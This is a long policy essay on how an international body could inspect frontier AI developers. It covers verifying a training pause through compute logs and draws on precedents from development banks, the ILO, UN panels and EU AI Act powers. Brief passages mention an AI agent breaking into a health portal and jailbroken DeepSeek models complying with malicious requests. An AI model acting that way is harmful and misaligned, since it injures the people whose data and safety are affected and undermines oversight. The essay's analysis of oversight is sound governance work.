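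Evaluators have also had to learn to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An international body could adopt similar rules, though it would also have to convince companies that its staff would not pass secrets to their own governments.

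### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

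The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

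Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because neither side has published the messages in question. Korbak may have shared something he should not have, even though his job was to talk to METR. But whichever account is true, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A law on inspections would need to state what staff may tell an inspector and protect them from dismissal for saying it. It would also help if inspectors could interview staff without a manager present.

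### Could an inspector confirm Anthropic's training delay?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

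Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said that an industry-wide pause would require a credible way to show that the leading laboratories had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

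An inspector would first have to establish that Anthropic had planned to start in November. She could look for schedules, chip reservations and budget approvals that staff wrote before the decision to wait. If these records showed that the necessary chips would not arrive until January, the company would have given up nothing by waiting.

She would then have to confirm that pretraining did not start early. Job logs would show what Anthropic's chips were doing in November and December, and Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to Anthropic, would have records of their own. Suppose Anthropic had used only the imaginary data centre from the previous section, which performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over six weeks, or about 3.6 million seconds, it could perform:

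4 × 10¹⁹ × 3.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

About 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations is more than enough to train a model at Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶. If the inspector could account for 90% of them, about 1.5 × 10²⁵ would remain unexplained. She could rule out a complete training run at the threshold, but not that the company had done the first 15% of one. She would have to trace nearly all the computing to be sure that pretraining had not begun.

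Developers constantly train smaller experimental models, so a company could also call the start of a large run an experiment and continue it in January. The inspector could check for this by examining the first copy of the new model saved after training began. If its weights were random, as they are at the start of an ordinary pretraining run, it was not built from an earlier model. She would have to see that copy soon after training began or rely on a record that nobody could have altered.

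An AAL-2 audit, on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose, could check the schedules, interview staff and compare a sample of the logs. Ruling out a hidden run with much confidence would require an AAL-3 audit. METR's team at Anthropic might already be able to do some of this if the company agreed. The public would probably have to accept the team's conclusion without seeing the figures, since Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

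The inspector would find it harder to determine whether the six weeks made anything safer. Security would be the easier part to check. The inspector could obtain a list of known weaknesses from November, see which ones Anthropic had fixed by January, and have experts attempt the same break-in before and after the fixes. The inspector could also use staff records to confirm that 100 people had moved to other work, but not to determine whether they had achieved anything.

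To assess alignment, an inspector would want to compare the new model with the one Anthropic would have trained in November, but that model does not exist. Anthropic could instead train two small models, one with its November methods and one with its January methods, and let outsiders test both with questions the company had never seen. A clear difference would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to a much larger model, and the tests might miss the kind of misbehaviour that matters most.

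Delaying the start of training also does not guarantee that a more capable model arrives later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI systems above a certain level of capability are developed, not by when a company begins to train them. If Anthropic used the six-week delay to find a faster training method, it could still finish on the original date. An inspector would therefore have to return when the model was complete and compare its abilities and completion date with what Anthropic had expected before the delay.

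## What makes an international finding change a company's conduct

International bodies have published findings about companies and governments for decades. Some of these bodies could threaten a loan or a country's trade, while others could only embarrass those they criticised. Comparing the effects of their findings helps test the sceptics' view that nothing would happen if an inspector discovered that a developer had kept training a model during a delay it had announced.

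### How development banks hear complaints

The World Bank lends to governments. Its sister organisation, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), lends to, and buys shares in, private companies in developing countries. Each has an office that hears complaints from people its projects have harmed.

The World Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review found that the Bank had ignored its own rules on resettlement when it helped pay for a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people in a borrowing country can complain that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its policies. The Panel's three members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have little reason to please its managers. They investigate the Bank, not the government or the builders. If they find a breach, the managers propose a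 plan to fix it, and the Bank's Board, which represents the member governments, decides whether to accept the plan.

This can affect private companies too. In 2014 and 2015, villagers in western Uganda complained that workers on a Bank-financed road had sexually abused local girls. The Panel had no power over the contractor, but the Bank controlled the project's funding and cancelled it in December 2015, before the Panel had finished its investigation. The Bank later changed its rules for contractors worldwide. Since 2021, it has been able to bar contractors from Bank-financed projects for two years if they fail to meet their duties to prevent sexual abuse.

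The IFC's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which dates from 1999, is a closer model for AI because the IFC's clients are companies. People affected by an IFC project's environmental and social impacts can complain to the Ombudsman, which reports to the Board (IFC, 2024). If the complainants and the company are both willing, the Ombudsman mediates. Otherwise, it can investigate whether the IFC followed its own policies.

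The Ombudsman gets its access from the loan contract. A typical IFC contract sets environmental and social conditions and lets both the IFC and the Ombudsman visit the borrower's sites, read its records, and talk to its employees and contractors. The company accepts these terms when it wants the money, before anything has gone wrong. If it later breaks the conditions, the IFC can hold back the next payment or, in a serious case, demand early repayment. This leverage shrinks as the IFC pays out the loan and disappears once the company has repaid it.

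CAO (2025), the Ombudsman's annual report, records 63 cases in 26 countries in the year to June 2025. The Ombudsman closed 18 of them, five through a mediated agreement. That 28% rate is not much higher than the rate for complaints that NCPs accept, even though NCPs have no loan to bargain with. But 18 cases is a small sample, and some of the other 13 may also have led to changes. The IFC put 88% of the recommendations from the Ombudsman's investigations into its action plans. However, that figure measures what the IFC promised to do, not how many people got back their land or income.

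Some of the agreements give outsiders a continuing role. CAO (2024) describes human rights monitors checking fields under agreements on forced and child labour that the Ombudsman helped to reach. An AI developer could similarly settle a complaint by letting an outside evaluator check one practice, such as how quickly it reports breaches.

The Ombudsman can also act on what it happens to learn. In 2020, while handling another complaint in Kenya, it heard allegations of child sexual abuse at schools run by Bridge International Academies, a company in which the IFC owned shares. The IFC sold its shares in 2022 and lost its influence over the company, but the Ombudsman continued its investigation. In 2024 the Board approved a plan for the IFC to fund support for survivors. The finding still had an effect because it concerned the IFC's own conduct as well as the company's.

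But the Board can also reject a finding. In June 2026, it overruled the Ombudsman's conclusion that the IFC had broken its own policies when it invested in Cambodian microfinance, according to the Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). The campaign group called the decision unprecedented. It meant that the IFC's managers did not have to draw up a plan for people who had lost land or gone hungry. If an AI monitor reported to a council of governments, a host state with enough allies on the council could get a finding rejected in the same way.

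### Jam v. IFC and the remedy policy

People who get no remedy from a complaint office can try a court. In 2008, the IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. After local people complained, the Ombudsman criticised the IFC in 2013, but the IFC disputed much of the criticism. In 2015, Budha Ismail Jam and other farmers and fishing communities sued the IFC in the United States for damage to farmland, air, water and marine life. ESCR-Net's *Budha Ismail Jam et al v International Finance Corporation* (2019) reports that an internal IFC audit found the power company had not followed an environmental and social plan that the loan required.

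The IFC argued that nobody could sue it. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, which in 1945 was almost complete. American law now lets people sue foreign governments over some of their commercial activities. On 27 February 2019, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the IFC has the narrower immunity governments have today, rather than the immunity they had in 1945, as Kim (2019) explains in *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

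The farmers still lost. A lower court dismissed the case in 2020 because the conduct their claim centred on took place in India rather than the United States. An appeal court agreed in 2021, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. After seven years, no judge had decided whether the IFC was responsible for the damage.

The IFC's policy changed more than the law did. On 3 April 2025, its Board approved a remedy framework for a three-year interim period. The framework covers preventing harm, preparing for it, access to remedy and the IFC's own contribution, and the IFC describes it as the first of its kind among development finance institutions. The lawsuit probably helped, but so did years of campaigning and a 2020 outside review that recommended such a framework.

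The framework does not make a general promise to compensate people. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, the IFC will use its influence to encourage clients to repair the harm, and will support activities such as fact-finding, technical help and community development. The IFC worries about the risks of paying for remedy directly. Bank Information Center's *BIC proposes Key Performance Indicators* welcomed the framework but warned that it could become a "feel-good initiative" without clear measures of success.

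Governments would have to consider whether an AI monitor could be sued before they set one up. If the monitor cleared a model that later caused a disaster, the victims might want to sue the monitor as well as the developer. Full immunity would protect the monitor from companies that sued to intimidate it, but would also prevent people harmed by its mistakes from suing it.

### How the ILO put pressure on Myanmar

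The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has no loans to withhold. Its members are states, but employers and unions also have votes. Under the ILO's constitution, a state can complain that another state is breaking a labour convention both have ratified. A delegate to the annual conference can also complain, including one who represents workers or employers. The ILO's Governing Body can then appoint a commission of inquiry, usually three independent experts.

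If a government does not carry out the commission's recommendations, Article 33 lets the Governing Body ask the conference to take whatever action it considers "wise and expedient". The 1919 constitution mentioned economic measures against governments, but the members replaced that wording in 1946. The conference has used Article 33 only three times, twice against Myanmar and once against Belarus.

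In the 1990s, Myanmar's military government forced villagers to build roads and railways and carry supplies for the army. Twenty-five workers' delegates complained in June 1996 that the government was breaking the ILO's convention on forced labour, which the country had ratified in 1955. The government refused to admit the ILO's commission of inquiry, so the commission took evidence from about 250 witnesses in neighbouring countries. It concluded in 1998 that forced labour was widespread and systematic.

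In June 2000, the ILO's conference used Article 33 for the first time. It recommended that governments, employers and unions review their dealings with Myanmar to make sure they were not helping its government use forced labour. This would take effect on 30 November unless Myanmar did enough to comply. In October, Myanmar's government strengthened an order against forced labour. It accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a complaints system in 2007, which let victims complain directly to the ILO. Hundreds of child soldiers later left the army through this system, although the authorities also jailed some people who had helped others to complain.

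The ILO lifted most of its restrictions on Myanmar in 2012, after the army had given up some power. The European Union had withdrawn its lower tariffs on Myanmar's exports in 1997 because of forced labour. It restored them in 2013, relying on the ILO's assessment that the situation had improved. Neither body was well placed to both establish the facts and control the tariffs.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Article 33. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, but partly because of the detention of the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. Many garment workers lost their jobs because of the ban, which is a serious objection to trade penalties. Forced labour declined over these years but did not end. In June 2025, the conference used Article 33 against Myanmar again, over forced labour and the suppression of unions after the 2021 coup.

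Companies responded mainly to other pressure. The underwear maker Triumph closed its Myanmar factory in 2002 after an activist campaign, and British American Tobacco sold its business there in 2003 after the British government asked it to leave. Villagers sued the American oil company Unocal in 1996, saying that soldiers guarding its pipeline had forced them to work, and the company agreed in 2004 to settle on confidential terms. The ILO's commission did not yet exist when the villagers sued, so its findings cannot have prompted the case.

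Like Thailand in aviation, Myanmar was a weaker country under pressure from stronger ones. Few governments would review their dealings with the United States because an international conference asked them to.

### The UN panel that named 85 companies

Soon after the ILO used Article 33, a UN panel tried to pressure companies directly. In 2000, while several foreign armies were fighting in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Security Council asked for a panel of experts to investigate who was profiting from the country's gold, diamonds and coltan, an ore used in electronics.

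The panel's October 2002 report recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies, and financial restrictions and travel bans on 54 people. It also named 85 companies it considered in breach of the OECD guidelines, including Anglo American, Barclays and De Beers. This was a bold use of the guidelines, because no National Contact Point (NCP) had examined the companies and the panel did not explain what most of them had done wrong. Many companies complained that they had not had a fair chance to see the allegations or reply.

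The Security Council responded in January 2003 by extending the panel's work and inviting the companies to answer. The panel held talks with many of them and published their replies. In its final report, in October 2003, it sorted the companies and people it had named into five groups. It considered some cases resolved and others provisionally resolved, as long as an NCP checked that the company kept its promises. It referred some unresolved cases to NCPs and others to governments, and put those who had not replied in a separate group.

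The panel wrote that marking a case "resolved" did not invalidate its earlier findings, so readers could not tell whether a company had done nothing wrong, had changed its behaviour or had left the Congo. Campaigners thought the panel had let companies off too easily, while the companies still had accusations against their names. An AI monitor could avoid this ambiguity by publishing its reason for closing each case.

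NCPs did little with the cases that reached them. They were still new to hearing complaints, and the panel could not share some of its evidence because it had promised its sources confidentiality. The Dutch NCP decided that the guidelines did not cover a company that had traded in Congolese minerals without investing there. Governments closed much of that gap when they revised the guidelines in 2011. The UK NCP did find against DAS Air, a cargo airline that had flown to and from eastern Congo during the war, but only in 2008, after the airline had gone out of business.

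The Security Council never imposed the restrictions that the panel had recommended for the 29 companies. It did create sanctions for people and firms that helped armed groups in the Congo. In 2007, after a successor group of UN experts had investigated the gold trade, the Council froze the assets of two Ugandan gold traders.

The UN experts' work had more influence on later laws than on the 85 companies. In 2010, the United States passed a law requiring companies listed on its stock exchanges to investigate and report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Congo or its neighbours and helped fund armed groups. The OECD wrote guidance on how to check a mineral supply chain, and the European Union made similar checks compulsory for many importers from 2021. The UN experts were one of many influences, which included campaign groups that had done their own research in the mines.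 The American law also led some buyers to avoid the region altogether, and honest miners lost income as a result.

### The database of companies in Israeli settlements

The UN human rights office has since used a more careful procedure to name companies linked to Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, including East Jerusalem. The UN Human Rights Council asked for a database of these companies in 2016. The office may list only companies involved in one of ten activities, such as supplying surveillance equipment to settlements or lending money to develop them. The first list, published in 2020, had 112 companies.

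The UN Human Rights Office's *Database of all business enterprises* (2025) explains how the office decides which companies to list. In 2024, the office asked the public for information and received 733 submissions with allegations against 596 companies. It told these companies about the allegations and gave them 60 days to respond. It then examined 215 cases in detail, sent each company its preliminary conclusion, and gave those it expected to list another 60 days to respond. Eighteen companies sent more information at this stage.

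The office listed a company if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was involved, a lower standard than a criminal court uses. A company could not keep itself off the list by refusing to answer. The office left out any company that showed reliable evidence within the second 60 days that it had stopped the activity. Companies could ask the office to publish their replies. The office concluded that 158 of the 215 companies belonged on the list.

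The human rights office contacted companies before it published, whereas the Congo panel named companies first and heard from many of them later. The office's procedure would suit an AI monitor quite well, especially for simple questions such as whether a developer published the test results it had promised.

The office lacked the money to review all the companies in its submissions, so a firm's absence from the list does not mean it has no links to settlements. It also cannot keep checking the companies already listed, and normally reviews an entry only when somebody sends new information. On 25 September 2026, it added 61 companies and removed five, bringing the total to 214. *UN expands list of companies linked to Israeli settlements* (Farge, 2026) reports that most are Israeli, but the list also includes Airbnb and Expedia.

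Israel's diplomats in Geneva called the UN database of companies with ties to Israeli settlements a "political tool" for a smear campaign against companies that they said had done nothing wrong (ABC News, *UN adds 61 companies to settlements blacklist over alleged Palestinian rights violations*, 2026). They had earlier argued that international law does not generally forbid business in areas of conflict (The Citizen, *More than 150 companies have ties to Israeli settlements, UN database shows*). The UN human rights office replies that the database is not a judicial process and does not decide whether a company has broken the law. It also cites the International Court of Justice's 2024 advisory opinion that states must not help maintain Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory.

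Both sides have a point. The office asks a mainly factual question and gives companies a fair chance to answer. But the Council chose to create a list for one occupied territory and not for others, and a listed company may suffer much as if a court had ruled against it. An AI monitor that examined only American developers, or only Chinese ones, would face the same accusation of bias even if every finding were accurate.

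The UN database's effect on the companies it lists is uncertain. ABC News reported that it is unclear whether being listed has cost them money. Some investors have used the database, however. In 2021, KLP, Norway's largest pension company, cited it when selling its shares in 16 companies with links to Israeli settlements, including the French train maker Alstom. *UN identifies 158 firms linked to Israeli settlements* (Larson, 2025) reported that the UN human rights office removed Alstom from the list in 2025. Alstom may have changed its business for other reasons.

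Governments have since acted more forcefully. Britain banned trade with the settlements in September 2026, and France and Canada announced similar measures. Farge attributed these bans to a surge in attacks by settlers, not to the database. The bans affect what companies can sell, whether or not the UN has listed those companies.

### The American sanctions on Francesca Albanese

The human rights office names companies as an institution, but Francesca Albanese, the UN expert on the Palestinian territories, did so under her own name, and the American government punished her personally. Her July 2025 report accused 60 companies and organisations, 20 of them based in the United States, of helping Israel wage a "genocidal campaign" in Gaza, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of her. She also urged the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for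 war crimes and genocide, to investigate American companies and their executives.

The United States imposed sanctions on her about a week later. In *Sanctioning Lawfare that Targets U.S. and Israeli Persons*, Rubio (2025) objected to her letters to companies and also accused her of antisemitism and support for terrorism. The sanctions were based on an order against people who directly help the ICC to pursue Americans or Israelis without their governments' consent. The order forbids anyone subject to American law to give her money, goods or services.

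Albanese is an Italian who lives in Tunisia, but the sanctions restrict her travel to the United States and her use of a flat she owns in Washington. They also affected the Middle East Studies Association, an American scholarly body, which had planned to invite her to speak online in January 2026 but feared severe penalties if it did, according to the Knight Institute's *The ICC Sanctions and the Exchange of Ideas Across Borders*.

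The UN did not let Albanese challenge the sanctions herself, so her husband and daughter sued. On 13 May 2026, a federal judge blocked the sanctions because they probably violated the right to free speech. Common Dreams' *'Albanese Has Done Nothing More Than Speak!' Judge Blocks Trump Sanctions* (2026) quotes her as saying the decision gave her "respite" but "the battle is not over". The government put her back on the sanctions list later that month. On 15 June, an appeals court let the sanctions stand while it considered the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Cali v. Trump* (2026), two of the three judges said that the American constitution does not protect what foreigners say abroad.

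On 23 November, a federal judge in a separate case ruled that the government may not punish Americans for sharing information with Albanese, the ICC or three Palestinian human rights groups. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, according to *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026). The November ruling does not give Albanese herself the same protection.

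The current sanctions order concerns the ICC, so it would not apply to a UN expert who asked OpenAI or Anthropic about safety tests. But an American president could issue a similar order about AI if he saw foreign scrutiny of these companies as a threat to national security. A foreign inspector could then lose access to American banks and software and be unable to travel to the United States. Under the appeal court's reasoning, she would have no free-speech claim for what she said abroad. American employees could probably still share information with her if the November ruling survived and courts applied it more widely. An international body would be safer from such an order if the United States had joined it and promised its staff immunity.

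Albanese's critics could reply that she brought the sanctions on herself by campaigning for prosecutions, which an inspector with a narrow technical job would not do. This difference is a good reason to keep a monitor's findings separate from calls for punishment, but a monitor would still have to write to American companies, as she did.

### Which penalties could reach a rich AI developer

Money was the most direct source of pressure in these cases, but a frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars from private investors does not need an IFC loan. The IFC does lend to companies that run data centres in poorer countries. People living near one of these data centres could complain about its water use, but their complaint would not cover safety tests on the models running there.

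Private lenders might have more influence, since companies borrow heavily to build the data centres that developers use. Many large banks already follow the Equator Principles, which draw on the IFC's standards and set voluntary rules for lending to big projects. The banks could add a rule that the main user of a new AI data centre must admit outside safety auditors. If only one bank insisted on this, the borrower would go to another. A developer with enough cash could also build its own data centres without a bank loan.

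Shareholders may act on a finding against a maker of trains or bulldozers but ignore a similar finding against a leading AI company. In August 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, sold its shares in the American machinery maker Caterpillar because Israeli forces had used the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. That November, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules behind such decisions, partly because it feared they would force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. These companies make up so much of the stock market that a large fund would find it expensive to avoid them.

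Contracts with customers look more promising, because even a well-funded developer needs customers. A government that buys AI for its hospitals or tax office could copy the IFC's access clause and require the developer to report incidents, keep records and let a named international body inspect them. A developer that refused an inspection could lose the contract and, as under the World Bank's rules for contractors, the right to bid for others. If many governments used the same clause, the developer would find it harder to play one against another. They would have to insist on the clause before they depended on the model, because a hospital that cannot work without a model cannot credibly threaten to stop using it.

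Governments that can fine a developer, as the EU can, or bar it from their markets could act on an international body's findings. The EU relied on the ILO in a similar way when it restored Myanmar's tariff preferences. Such findings would especially help governments that have the power to ban a model but not the staff to test it.

People could sue a developer in its home country without the government's help. Suppose that Australian patients sued OpenAI in California over the Medicare breach. Unlike the IFC, the company could not claim immunity as an international organisation, and it probably would have made many of its decisions about how to test and supervise the agent in California. A judge could order it to hand over internal messages. An NCP's conclusion that OpenAI had warned Australia too late would help the patients' lawyers decide which messages to ask for, even if the judge gave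 the conclusion no weight. But the patients would have to prove that the breach had harmed them, which would be difficult when its direct effects were minor. OpenAI could also settle on confidential terms, as Unocal did, in which case the public might never see the messages.

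## Whether the United States, China and the European Union would back such a body

Few of these penalties would work if the governments that host developers or control their largest markets opposed them. The United States has the most power over frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are based there. China hosts most of their serious foreign rivals. The European Union has only smaller developers, such as France's Mistral, but American developers want its customers. In late 2026, the United States opposed any international monitor, China praised global governance without offering access to its companies, and the EU could already require developers to answer questions.

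### American opposition to UN oversight

The United States once led the UN's work on AI. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

The Trump administration has reversed that position. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the members of the UN's Scientific Panel, which has no power over any company. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected efforts to create a global framework for AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying governments should approach the technology "through the lens of opportunity".

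The United States seems unlikely to back the framework Guterres wants. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said his government would monitor AI through the Department of Justice. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

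The administration's main argument is economic. Trump said that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it. American officials also have reason to doubt that a UN inspectorate would be fair, since it would spend most of its time in American laboratories and answer to a membership that includes China and Russia. The administration's sanctions on the UN rapporteur Francesca Albanese suggest that it would actively resist such a body rather than just ignore it.

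Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But isolation does the United States little harm here, because no other government can force a laboratory in San Francisco to admit inspectors.

The US administration does accept some international arrangements. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that after Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had earlier described a possible "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. Like the arms control deals of the early 1970s, this arrangement involves no neutral body,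 so each government would learn only what the other chose to report. Other affected countries would receive no reports, including Australia in the case of its Medicare portal.

A future president might be more sympathetic to international monitoring, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could instead pass an ordinary law letting international staff accompany American inspectors. This would need fewer votes, but a later Congress could repeal it.

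### What the companies promised at the White House

On 29 September, a week after his UN speech, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

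Trump called the voluntary accord with AI companies "morally binding". He planned to appoint someone to oversee it and a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). A developer has a strong motive to expose a rival's mistakes, but it cannot see the rival's records.

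The outside audits are the most useful part of the accord. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety framework, which outsiders can rarely do now. But the reports go to the company's directors, who have a duty to its shareholders, not to the public or foreign governments. A good auditor might also find that a company's controls worked as designed, even if the design was too weak.

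American financial auditing once had a similar weakness. Companies chose and paid their auditors, and the profession largely supervised itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors. The accord provides for no such body, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. If Congress did so, international staff could start by reviewing the auditors' work, which would be less intrusive than inspecting the companies.

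### Which American officials test models

The American government can already examine frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. When the department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore has the skills to help an international body, but would be unwilling to do so under its current instructions.

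CAISI also tests foreign models. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company had published the weights and anyone could run the models on their own computers. An international body could test any open model in this way from its first day, but it would learn nothing in this way about models that a company had not released.

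The DeepSeek results may well be accurate, but they came from an agency instructed to promote American AI, so Chinese officials had an obvious reason to dismiss them. Those officials would find it harder to dismiss the same results from a team that included Chinese scientists.

National governments will have to run some tests themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Its experts need classified information to judge the answers, and the United States would not share that information with inspectors from other countries. An international body could at most confirm that the test took place and that the company acted on the result.

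California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, has gone further than the federal government. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the most serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California could publish what it learns, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so it could not promise an international body access to a laboratory.

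### China's support for global governance

Chinese officials have spoken much more favorably about international oversight. At the UN Security Council in September, China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose oversight within the UN framework.

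China has not yet had to give up anything for this support. As long as the United States refuses to take part, nobody will ask China to open DeepSeek's offices to foreigners. When Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier models, China had not signed it, even though it committed nobody to building a monitor. China and the United States did both adopt the Carolina Principles, along with other members of the G20 group of large economies. The principles discourage AI-specific laws and favor using each industry's existing rules where possible, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

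China allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into its chemical plants, as the United States does. It might accept AI inspectors on similar terms, but it would probably insist that they have equal access to American laboratories.

The Chinese government can already examine the country's AI developers. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it usually has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can ask about its training data and algorithms. A national standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The authorities could use the same powers to demand evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. But an international body would not want to rely on tests designed partly for political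 censorship, and Chinese law restricts what companies may tell foreign authorities. For example, a company needs official approval to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xi called its creation "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Mills reports that most are low- and middle-income countries and that WAICO emphasises development and technology sharing over safety and rights.

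WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no right to inspect a company, demand its records or hear complaints. WAICO therefore looks more like a development agency than a monitor. Its members could give it more powers later, but those powers would cover few frontier developers outside China.

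WAICO could still be useful to a future monitor. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, so the UN does not treat it as a hostile rival. WAICO could train officials in poorer countries to test models, or collect incident reports from governments that distrust American institutions. Researchers could combine its reports with those of the OECD or the EU if they used the same definitions; otherwise, there might be two incomplete records of AI incidents.

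The UN's members disagree even about less ambitious ideas. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI and development but gave nobody power over companies. Only 79 of the UN's 193 members voted for it, with 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Some of these governments had backed the call for control of frontier AI two months earlier, so their votes are not evidence that they oppose monitoring.

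### What the EU can make a developer do

The EU, a union of 27 states founded by treaty, shows that an international body can compel private AI companies to follow its rules if states give it enough power. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules, and EU courts can settle disputes.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The imaginary data centre from the earlier sections, at 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about three days:

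10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can use four main powers:

- It can require the developer to hand over documents and information.
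- It can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code.
- It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for false or incomplete answers and for refusing an evaluation, as well as for breaking the rules themselves.

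If an OpenAI agent broke into a Spanish health portal instead of an Australian one, the AI Office could ask OpenAI when its staff first learned of the breach. Unlike with an NCP, the company could not decline to answer. A developer with annual sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for a misleading answer.

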